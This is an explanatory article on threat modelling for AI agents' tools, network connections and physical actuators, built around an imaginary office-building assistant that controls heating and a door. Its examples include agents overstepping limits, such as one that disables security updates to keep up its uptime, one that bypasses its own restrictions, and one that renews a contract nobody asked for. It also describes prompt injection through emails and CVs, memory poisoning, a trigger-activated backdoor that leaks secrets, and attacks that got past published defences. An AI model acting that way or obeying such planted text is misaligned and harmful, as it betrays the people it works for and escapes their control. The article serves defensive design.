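# Threat modelling for AI agents' action channels and physical actuators

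## What is threat modelling, and what is an agent's action channel?

Threat modelling is the structured analysis of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and what to do about it. Engineers do it mainly at the design stage, when changes are still easy to make. The resulting threat model describes the system, what in it is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and the countermeasures its designers have chosen. Microsoft was using threat modelling on its software products by the late 1990s. Security agencies and companies now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions over several steps. An agent's action channels are the routes by which its decisions change something outside the model, such as a tool that sends email, a connection to another computer, or a motor.

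### Shostack's four questions

Many teams organise threat modelling around four deliberately plain questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, settled on between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) argues that the questions fit anything from crossing a busy street to a corporate decision, and warns against rephrasing them.

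As an example, the manager of an imaginary office building has put an AI assistant in charge of routine requests. The assistant reads tenants' emails, books meeting rooms, adjusts the heating and unlocks the side door for deliveries.

The first question is "What are we working on?" The team draws or writes down the part of the system that it can currently change, which here is the assistant, its incoming mail, and its links to the heating and the door. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" includes everything already finished, which leads people to reopen old decisions that are hard to change.

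The next question is "What can go wrong?" A stranger could send an email that tricks the assistant into opening the side door. The assistant could also misread an honest request and switch off the heating during a frost. Shostack keeps the question broad so that managers and engineers can both answer it without spending the meeting arguing over what counts as a threat.

A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, eliminating it, accepting it, or transferring it to someone else, as people do when they buy insurance. The building's manager might have a guard confirm each unlocking, or might remove the assistant's control of the door. Shostack describes a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which the company never uses again. Securing them is work with no benefit, so the sensible response is to stop collecting them.

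Teams also have to decide which risks to address first. For AI services with very many users, Microsoft's guidance is to rank risks by severity rather than by the traditional formula of impact multiplied by likelihood, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may still occur thousands of times a day. Microsoft advises using likelihood only to choose the response, since human reviewers can handle rare disasters but frequent failures need automatic controls.

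The last question, "Did we do a good job?", has the weakest answers. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article for software developers, that there was no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. Shostack's tests are still mostly indirect, such as whether the participants would do it again and whether hired testers and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems than before. Most threat models are useful without coming close to proving that a system is secure.

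### Assets, adversaries and boundaries

An asset is anything worth protecting. For ordinary software, that usually means data and passwords. Microsoft's list for AI systems adds users' safety, their trust in the output, and the integrity of an agent's actions and of downstream effects. In Microsoft's experience, teams tend to under-protect the abstract assets, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

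An adversary is a person or group who might attack. It helps to know what they want and how the system could help them get it, whether or not its designers meant it to. For example, a burglar wants the building's side door open, while a competitor of one of the tenants might want access to the calendar.

A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker could influence it or extract something from it. Agents have a large attack surface, and every tool, external data source, memory store or other component adds to it, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

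A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. Hernan and colleagues call boundaries the most subjective part of threat modelling because trust is always for a particular purpose, as when people trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their spark plugs. In the building, emails from the manager and from an unknown courier arrive by the same route but need very different treatment, so a boundary belongs between the courier and the assistant. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* identified trust boundaries as places where an attacker is likely to get a first foothold.

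Teams often put all this on a data flow diagram. A circle stands for a process, which is a running program, and two parallel lines stand for a data store, such as a file or database. A rectangle stands for an "interactor", which is a person or system outside the team's control. One-way arrows show data moving, and a dotted line shows a trust boundary.

The drawing exposes omissions. Hernan and colleagues work through a fictional company that gathers sales figures from its staff's laptops and analyses them on a server. In their first diagram, data flows into a database but nobody reads it. The customer had never mentioned the readers, but they matter for security, so the second diagram includes them. It also reduces the sales staff and all their software to plain rectangles on the far side of the dotted line, because the server's designers can assume nothing about what happens on a laptop.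 An attacker who controls one need not run the company's program on it.

### STRIDE

When people look at a blank diagram and ask what can go wrong, they list only the threats they happen to remember. STRIDE is a checklist that helps them find the others. Two Microsoft employees set it out in an internal memo dated 1 April 1999, which, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for more than a decade. The name is an acronym of six types of threat, each of which breaks a property that a secure system should have.

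| Threat | Property it breaks | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: knowing who someone is | A web page imitates a login screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity: only proper changes happen | Someone alters data on its way across a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: people cannot deny their acts | A user denies sending a message, and no signature exists to settle it |
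| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the right people see data | A user reads a file without having permission |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system works when needed | A program takes up all the storage, so that nobody else can save anything |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: people do only what they may | A missing check lets an ordinary user become an administrator |

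Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, also distinguished threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is an event that could do harm, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes the event possible, and an attack is what a malicious person does to exploit the flaw. Their definition of a threat covers events "malicious or otherwise", and their examples include files that a user deletes by mistake. This broad definition is useful for agents because much of the worry about them concerns harm that no attacker intended.

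A team goes through its diagram element by element. Hernan and colleagues apply all six threat types to processes, but only tampering, disclosure and denial of service to stores and flows, and only spoofing and repudiation to interactors. Suppose the diagram of the building has one process (the assistant), one store (its saved notes), three interactors (the manager, the tenants, and the controls for heating and door) and seven flows between them. That gives 6 + 3 + 6 + 21 = 36 combinations of element and threat. A sensible team will dismiss most of them in a sentence each.

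Clearing all 36 still would not prove the building safe. Components that each resist a threat on their own may fail to resist it once joined. Hernan and colleagues admit that threats often appear then, because the joined system breaks an assumption that one of its parts relied on. Agents consist largely of components joined in this way, which is one reason some authors find that classic threat models fit them badly.

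### The agent loop and the control loop

"Agent" has no settled definition, but the official definitions have converged. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and a range of discretion in using them. The vocabulary for attacks on agents is less settled. NIST published a draft terminology in November 2026 and invited comments until 18 December.

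An agent works in a loop. In the office building, one turn goes as follows.

1. The manager has set a goal: deal with tenants' requests and keep the rooms comfortable.
2. An observation comes in, in this case an email complaining that a meeting room is cold.
3. The model plans, which in practice means that it generates text setting out what to do next.
4. It draws on memory, where an earlier note records that this room warms up slowly.
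5. It produces an action: a line of text, in an agreed format, that names the heating tool and a new temperature. The scaffolding reads the line and calls the heating system.
6. The heating system returns a result, the scaffolding adds it to the text that the model will process next, and the loop begins again.

Step 5 matters because a language model on its own only produces text. Other software turns that text into an action, and that software can also block the action. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, calls this software the harness and treats it as a natural place for checks and logs, because the agent's actions have to pass through it.

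Engineers of thermostats, autopilots and chemical plants have long worked with a circle of much the same shape. A sensor measures some quantity in a physical process. A controller compares the measurement with a desired value, the set point, and computes a command. An actuator (a device such as a motor, valve, lock or brake) turns the command into a physical effect, the process responds, and the sensor measures again. In the simplest kind of controller the command is proportional to the gap between the two values:

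u = K × (r − y)

Here r is the set point, y the measurement, K a fixed number and u the command. If K is 20 per cent of valve opening per degree, a radiator valve is 60 per cent open when the room is at 17 degrees and the set point is 20. At 19 degrees, the valve is 20 per cent open.

| Agent loop | Control loop |
|---|---|
| Goal | Set point |
| Observation | Sensor reading |
| Planning | The controller's rule |
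| Memory | Values the controller keeps from earlier readings |
| Action | Command to the actuator |
| Result | Response of the physical process |

The two loops meet wherever an agent's action ends at an actuator. Often the agent's loop sets the target for the control loop, such as when the assistant changes the set point from 20 to 22 degrees and an ordinary controller, which has no access to emails, moves the valve. In some robots, the model does more of the controller's job. A vision-language-action model, for example, takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements.

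In both loops, a false input also leads to a wrong action even when every component works as designed. A thermostat next to a hot lamp, for example, will let the room go cold. But the thermostat's sensor reading is only a number, so it can't change the rule the controller follows. A language-model agent lacks this protection, because an email it reads can contain instructions that it may then follow.

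### Three kinds of action channel

NIST limits its inquiry to agents whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which is a reasonable test of what counts as an action channel. Action channels fall into three kinds, depending on what they connect to.

Tools are software functions or services that an agent can call, for example to add an appointment to a calendar or run code. Network connections let an agent reach other computers, for example to place an order on a shop's website. Physical actuators move or switch things in the material world, and the most familiar is probably the smart lock on a front door.

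Real actions tend to cross these categories. When the assistant opens the side door, it calls a software function, the function sends a message over the building's network, and the message draws back a bolt. Each step has its own weaknesses and quite possibly its own supplier, so a threat model has to follow the command from the function call to the bolt. Outward channels are not always obvious. Even an agent that opens a web page only to read it sends a request to the site, and the Frontier Model Forum describes attackers who trick an agent into visiting an address that carries private data to whoever runs the site. One remedy is to stop agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already in a public index.

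Whether anyone can undo a mistake also depends on what the channel connects to. A deleted appointment is easy to restore, but if an agent unlocks a door by mistake, a burglar may get in before anyone locks it again. NIST asked respondents to what extent rollbacks of unwanted agent actions have been implemented, and it listed machinery, internet-connected devices and web services among the things agents interact with.

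### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives inside content the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions.

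This happens because the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside content reach the language model as one stretch of text, and the model predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process enforces a distinction between instructions and information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. SQL injection is a much older attack, in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fully prevent it because databases have a way to mark input as data and never as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will.

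If so, training a model to resist injection, or filtering what it reads, makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, the security term for a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The practical advice is to assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and to use ordinary software to restrict what the agent can then do. For the building, this means asking what a stranger could do with direct control of the heating and the door.

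Memory poisoning exploits the same weakness with a delay. An attacker plants false or malicious content in the information an agent stores and later relies on. The agent may act on it weeks afterwards, during a different task, when the web page or email it came from is gone. The victim then has little reason to connect the agent's action to the attack.

People already try this, mostly for mundane purposes. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. It found 50 distinct attempts to write a promotional message into an assistant's memory, typically through a button that offered to summarise a page. The attempts came from 31 companies, all real businesses rather than criminal gangs. Whether an attempt worked depended on the assistant and changed over time. Users of most assistants can inspect the stored memories and delete any they do not recognise.

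### Three sources of harm

An agent run for a good purpose may do harm because an attacker has hijacked it, or because it errs or pursues the wrong goal. Some people also deliberately use agents to attack others. Threat modelling of an agent's action channels deals with hijacking and error. Deliberate misuse raises different problems, such as who should have access to powerful models, and both the Frontier Model Forum and NIST exclude it from agent security.

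Both agents and people make errors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets a goal as written but defeats its purpose. Microsoft warns that users may mistake a system's output for expert judgement, or assume safeguards exist when they don't.

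US agencies have recently distinguished hijacking from error in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which uses "super intelligence" where NIST's January notice used "artificial intelligence". The document defines a control incident by an agent's significant "uninstructed" actions. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An assistant that bypasses its own restrictions to let a parcel in, without anyone having tampered with it, has therefore caused a control incident, but one that opens the side door because of a malicious email has not, because it followed an adversary's instruction. The agencies expressly include the unauthorised use of physical actuators.

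A hijacked agent and an agent that misunderstands its goal can both open the door to a burglar, but the remedies differ. Screening incoming mail may stop some hijackings, but it won't prevent an agent from misunderstanding its goal. Narrower permissions help in both cases because an agent without access to the lock cannot open the door.

Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. The Australian guidance describes an insider who asks a company's update agent to install a security patch and clear the firewall's logs, and the agent does both. It makes more sense to treat this as a hijacking than as misuse. Although the insider used an agent to attack, the agent belongs to the victim and can do things the insider can't. The company's own threat model could also have caught the flaw, which was that the agent had write access to the whole file system when its job was to install patches.

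## Why analyse what an agent can do separately from its goals and memory?

The main reason to analyse an agent's action channels separately from its goals and memory is that the same bad decision does very different harm depending on which channels are open when the agent makes it. If the update agent had been able to write only where patches go, the insider's request to clear the firewall's logs would have failed even though the agent accepted it.

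The Frontier Model Forum compares two agents compromised by the same prompt injection. One runs in a tight sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with narrow permissions and does little damage. The other can reach the file system and stored passwords, so the injection could make it leak data or change the system without authorisation.

The Forum judges a tool by what data it can reach, what state it can change, and whether it can send anything past set boundaries. "State" means the current condition of a system, such as a stored record, a setting or the position of a bolt. In the imaginary office building, the assistant can use the heating control to read temperatures and change a set point, but not to send anything out. Through its email account, it can read and delete tenants' correspondence and write to anyone. The lock gives it almost no data and no way to send anything, yet may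 be the most dangerous tool in the building at night, so a team also has to assess how much harm each change of state could do.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the argument in logical form for a harder case, a model with a malicious behaviour hidden inside it that waits for a trigger. Such a model leaks a secret only if

S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

where ∧ means "and". S is access to a secret, T is the trigger going off, A is the authority to propose or carry out an action, E is a permitted route out, and R is an attacker able to receive and decode the result. Removing any one of the five prevents the leak. Only T depends on what happens inside the model. A designer can check S, A and E by going through the agent's permissions, without knowing whether the model is sound.

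### The confused deputy

A program can do harm even when every part of it works as designed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

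Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Customers had good reasons to send their notes to other directories, some people had legitimate access to the compiler's own directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file there. According to Hardy, the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the engineers added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using. The engineers first added a way to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

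Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Customers would hand over a capability for the file where they wanted their notes written. Someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and couldn't get access just by knowing its name.

The building's assistant also takes direction from two people, since the manager gives it control of the door and a courier's email supplies some of the text it acts on. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote which file, so they could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separation, so its designers have to limit the damage instead. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing, a rule of thumb from an online discussion. Under this rule, an assistant reading the courier's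 email shouldn't be able to unlock the side door, because the courier can't.

### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical organisation in which the agent that approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers is a confused deputy. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually start to rely on its output.

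An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. Neither the attacker nor, presumably, the tool has the authority to approve a payment, but the agent does. The attacker uses that authority by sending the agent carefully crafted requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not do.

The logs look normal because they record which account acted and what it did. The agent's account did approve the payment, and approving payments is its job. An investigator would need to know where the request came from. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording who started the task and the relevant context along with each action and its result.

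The scenario also shows why a team can't rate a tool's risk by its permissions alone. The "low-risk" label may have been fair for the tool by itself, but the tool's output went to an agent that could spend money.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A simple rule of thumb helps designers spot dangerous combinations of access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent may collect the private data and send it out. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails. External communication includes loading an image from a website, and even showing the user a link to click.

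Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, calls external communication by far the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making the agent much less useful. In June 2026, OpenAI took this approach when it began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says injections can still reach the model and affect its behaviour or the accuracy of its answers.

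Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a 2019 guideline for programmers of the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had noted as a similar idea. Under Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

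An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The designers could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. They could keep it away from real data and systems, which removes B. They could also let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a human check, which restricts C.

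| What the agent has | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input, private data, external communication | Ruled out | Ruled out without supervision |
| Untrusted input, a sensitive system or private data, power to change state but not to communicate externally | Not covered | Ruled out without supervision |
| Untrusted input and private data only | Allowed | Allowed |
| Untrusted input and power to act, but nothing sensitive within reach | Allowed | Allowed |
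| Private data and power to act, but only trusted input | Allowed | Allowed |

### Harm without data theft

The second row of the table matters most for physical actuators. If a stranger's email gets the assistant to open the side door, the stranger has stolen no data, and the attack would work even if the assistant could not send messages. The lethal trifecta therefore doesn't cover this attack. Willison (2025) acknowledged in the series of posts *Prompt injection* that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomed Meta's inclusion of changes of state.

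Willison then found a problem with Meta's rule. Its diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", but an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B was meant to include any sensitive system. An agent without B can act freely, but only on systems that don't matter, such as a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

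On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule covers a wrong movement if someone has classed the machine as sensitive. Suppose a robot arm reads the labels on parcels and sorts them. Strangers write the labels, so it has A, and it moves things, so it has C. A team that takes B to mean private data would let the arm run unsupervised, unless it also asked whether the arm could injure somebody. Meta's worked examples are all software agents, so they offer little help with this decision.

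Neither rule covers a wrong movement that no attacker caused. Meta's rule allows an arm that reads only trusted labels, because it has only B and C, but the arm can still misjudge a distance and hit someone. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve.

### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Meta intends its rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and models have improved since. In October 2025, a team of 14 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and related attacks. Willison reported that the researchers got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts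 against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running in its automatic mode with recent models, and none succeeded.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't remove the need to limit the channels. Even if the attempts were independent and the true success rate were 0.4 per cent, all 720 would still fail about one time in twenty, and attackers can keep trying. Willison also doubted that the automatic mode could stop harmful third-party software that an agent installs during ordinary work, and responded by putting more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

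*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a further, theoretical limit, which applies when an agent receives exactly the same information whether or not an action is appropriate. Suppose an email tells the building's assistant that the manager has approved a late delivery, but a burglar could have sent the same email. If the assistant opens the door with probability p, it refuses honest couriers with probability 1 − p and admits burglars with probability p. These two error rates add up to 1, however capable the model is.

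The theorem does not imply that every deployment contains such a pair of situations. Where one exists, the remedy is to give the agent information that distinguishes the two situations, for example from a list of approved deliveries that only the manager can edit.

### Can the parts be separated at all?

The main objection to analysing channels separately is that an agent's parts affect one another. A tool is an input as well as an output, because its result becomes part of the text the model processes next. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can therefore inject instructions as well as run malicious code. Even a tool's description can influence the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

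The tools need not be compromised either. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), the agent, its tools and the services behind them are all uncompromised, and the attacker can only write something the agent will later read, such as a product review or an email. The agent then mistakes the attacker's data for data from a trusted source. In the building, the model might mistake a line in a courier's email for an entry in the booking system. The line contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions could miss it.

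Actions can also change an agent's memory. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous agents, uses the open-source assistant OpenClaw as its case study. An injected instruction could make OpenClaw rewrite its own memory files, so the malicious behaviour would survive a restart. This exposes a weakness in the Rule of Two, which treats a new session as a fresh start. If the building's assistant saves a note from a courier's email on Monday and reads it on Tuesday, the note brings the courier's text into Tuesday's session and should count as untrusted input.

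In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that most studies of separate components miss the most dangerous threats because these often arise where components meet. They describe a poisoned memory that misleads the model, which then misuses an email tool to send a harmful script to other agents. A team that examined the memory, the email tool and the other agents separately could approve all three without noticing that an attack could pass between them.

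Goals are also hard to leave out. OpenAI describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A team would not find this problem in a list of the agent's permissions unless they compared the list with the agent's task.

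These points are correct, but a team can still start with the separate parts as long as it doesn't stop there. OpenAI advises teams to model the components first, because that is easier than modelling a broad system, and then to trace each path from untrusted text to a consequential effect. On each path, the team looks for an independent boundary, a control that still works when the agent is mistaken or manipulated. One of OpenAI's measures for comparing agents is the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to decide. For the building's assistant, this is an open door, or a request on a guard's screen if the guard must confirm each unlocking.

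Part of this tracing can be automated. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies the Rule of Two to whole teams of agents. Its method labels functions U if they bring in untrusted input, P if they supply private data, and C if they change something or send data outside. It then maps the paths that text can take between agents. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent with a C function.

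Suppose the building's manager splits the assistant into three agents. One reads incoming mail, another looks up tenants' records, and the last operates the door using notes from the other two. The first two each have one of the three properties, so each passes when checked alone. The door agent passes too, because it reads no outside mail. But the team fails, because a courier's words can reach the door agent through the first agent's notes. The paper finds the same fault in a team of agents that handles payments. In the corrected version, no model reads anything an outside sender wrote except specific fields extracted by ordinary software.

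Path tracing works best when each channel does one thing. A lock can only lock and unlock, so a team can work out every effect of controlling it. A shell, a tool that runs commands on a computer, has too many effects to list. OpenAI warns that a shell combined with unrestricted outgoing connections can bypass higher-level controls. For an agent with a shell, the list of tools no longer describes what the agent can do, so the team has to work from what the surrounding computer and network permit.

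## Which published methods model threats to software agents, and how do they treat tools?

Several published methods model threats to software agents, each from a different starting point. MAESTRO starts with the layers of technology that make up an agent. The security community OWASP publishes lists of what goes wrong, and the research organisation MITRE keeps a catalogue of what attackers do. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and works back to the steps that would achieve it. It makes sense to combine these methods, because the lists show which threats to look for and a diagram such as an attack tree shows how one threat leads to another.

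### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The analyst draws the agent's components and the data flowing between them, then assigns each part to one of seven layers:

1. Foundation models: the language model itself.
2. Data operations: the documents and databases the agent draws on.
3. Agent frameworks: the software that runs the agent's loop and calls its tools.
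4. Deployment and infrastructure: the computers and networks underneath.
5. Evaluation and observability: tests, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance: protective controls and the rules the system must meet.
7. Agent ecosystem: other agents, and tools from outside suppliers.

The analyst lists the threats at each layer and looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. This produces a set of attack paths and some assurance that the team hasn't overlooked a layer.

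Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe TITO, a program they built to do part of threat modelling by scanning an agent's source code. Their sample agent has five tools, which run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds.

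The most severe single finding was a secret key that the agent sent to an outside address, which ordinary scanners also catch. The MAESTRO layers helped more with a chain of weaknesses. A user's text reached the model unchecked (layer 1), the model's output determined which tools ran (layer 3), and the tools acted with the application's full privileges (layer 4). One successful prompt injection would therefore give an attacker roughly the powers of someone logged in to the machine, along with access to the database and a way to send data out. Because the agent stored its conversations, the injection could also affect later ones. In four of the other findings, data passed between components without a check. A busy team might have ignored each of them, but together they left data unchecked all the way from the user to the database.

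MAESTRO seems to have changed how serious the findings looked more than how many there were. Leath and Huang acknowledge this, and they don't report what an analyst using STRIDE alone would have found in the same code. They are also promoting their own tool. TITO mainly covers layers 1 to 3, because source code contains little information about how a company monitors its agents or which outside services it trusts. It also produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, so many that a team would depend heavily on how the program ranked them.

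MAESTRO has no separate layer for tools. Leath and Huang put the choice of a tool in layer 3 and its effects in layer 4. Schneider's *Threat modeling agentic AI* (2026) puts a malicious tool from an outside supplier in layer 7. These placements are compatible, but a team that files its findings by layer may record one tool's problems in three places.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, proposes a different set of seven layers. One is tool execution, and the others are the foundation model, cognition, memory, coordination between agents, the ecosystem and governance. Chu attributes every surveyed attack on the tool layer to "principal trust inversion", which roughly means that the agent takes direction from content it should not trust. Chu also classifies attacks by when they take effect: within one call to the model, within a session,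 across sessions, or through something hidden in the model or its training. MAESTRO's layers don't distinguish attacks by timing, although the remedy may depend on it.

### OWASP's threat taxonomy and Top 10

OWASP has published two main lists for agents. *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* describes families of threats, such as memory poisoning, tool misuse and privilege compromise. The analyst describes the agent, then follows a decision path to find which families apply. Each family leads to a "playbook" of countermeasures.

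The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* is a shorter list of the most serious risks. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors.

| Code | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
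| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it inherited |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other component from outside is compromised |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary text leads the agent to run harmful code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted information distorts the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
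| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One false signal spreads through automated steps and grows |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent acts against its purpose on its own, and may conceal it |

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, names a real incident or a known attack for six of the ten problems it lists, but none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or human trust. It gives no figures on how often each problem occurs, so the list is best read as expert judgement about what matters.

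The tool entry, ASI02, covers tools that work as their makers intended. *Tool Misuse*, by the security company Zealynx, lists three conditions that make misuse likely. A tool may have more authority than the task needs. Its description may be ambiguous or altered by an attacker, so that the agent picks the wrong tool. Or the agent may combine tools that are each safe alone into an unsafe action. If the tool came from an untrustworthy source, the problem belongs under ASI04.

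Agents can misuse tools without an attacker's involvement. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* lists prompt injection as a cause, but also ambiguous instructions, unsafe delegation and misalignment. It also describes "loop amplification", in which an agent calls a tool repeatedly, without limit, as happened by accident in a company's automated ordering system. The usual countermeasures are narrow permissions for each tool, a sandbox, checks on the values the agent passes to the tool, and a policy check on every call.

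The privilege entry, ASI03, covers whose authority the agent uses. Agents often inherit a user's or a system's identity, including its passwords, access tokens and delegated rights. Aikido, another security company, gives three examples: an agent that keeps login keys in its memory, an agent that passes a task to another without limiting the rights that go with it, and the confused deputy. The remedies are separate identities for agents, credentials that expire quickly, permissions limited to the task, and an authorisation check on every action.

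The two entries overlap. The incident in which the update agent cleared the firewall's logs counts as tool misuse because the agent had write access it didn't need, and as privilege abuse because it let someone outside the privileged group use its authority. The overlap is harmless as long as the team uses the list to find problems, but it makes counts by category unreliable.

Chu objects more broadly to lists sorted by type of attack, because a designer can't tell from the type alone where to put a control. A tiny mathematical change to the model's input and a false document planted in the agent's memory may both count as "adversarial inputs", but the first is fixed in the model and the second in the memory system. OWASP's playbooks partly address this, though a team still has to match them to its own design.

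None of the ten categories mentions physical harm. An office assistant unlocking the side door for a burglar would presumably be classed as tool misuse, and so would one leaking data. A team with physical actuators has to consider the severity of the outcome separately.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary cyber attacks. It organises attacks by tactic, which is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, and technique, which is a way of achieving it. It also contains countermeasures and case studies. An analyst uses ATLAS to lay out an attack as a sequence of techniques, then looks for places to interrupt it.

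MITRE (2026) modelled threats to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. It matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, drew the flow of each attack, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking a chokepoint is more useful than blocking a step that attackers can easily replace.

The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) record 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025, including new ones for agents. By November there were 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS is now released monthly. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) cites the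 edition consulted in September 2026 as version 2026.01. Because ATLAS changes so often, a threat model that relies on it needs to record the edition used.

Users can also filter ATLAS by "technique maturity", the strength of the evidence that a technique works. The grade "feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in research. A team with limited time can start with the techniques that have stronger evidence, although a technique that is only "feasible" today may later get a higher grade.

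ATLAS describes adversaries, so it is a poor guide to harm that no attacker causes, such as when an agent misreads an honest request and calls the wrong tool. OWASP's tool entry does cover this case.

### Attack trees and scenarios

An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. The attacker needs all of the steps joined by "and", but only one of those joined by "or". The tree therefore shows which single control would stop an attack and which would only force the attacker to take another route.

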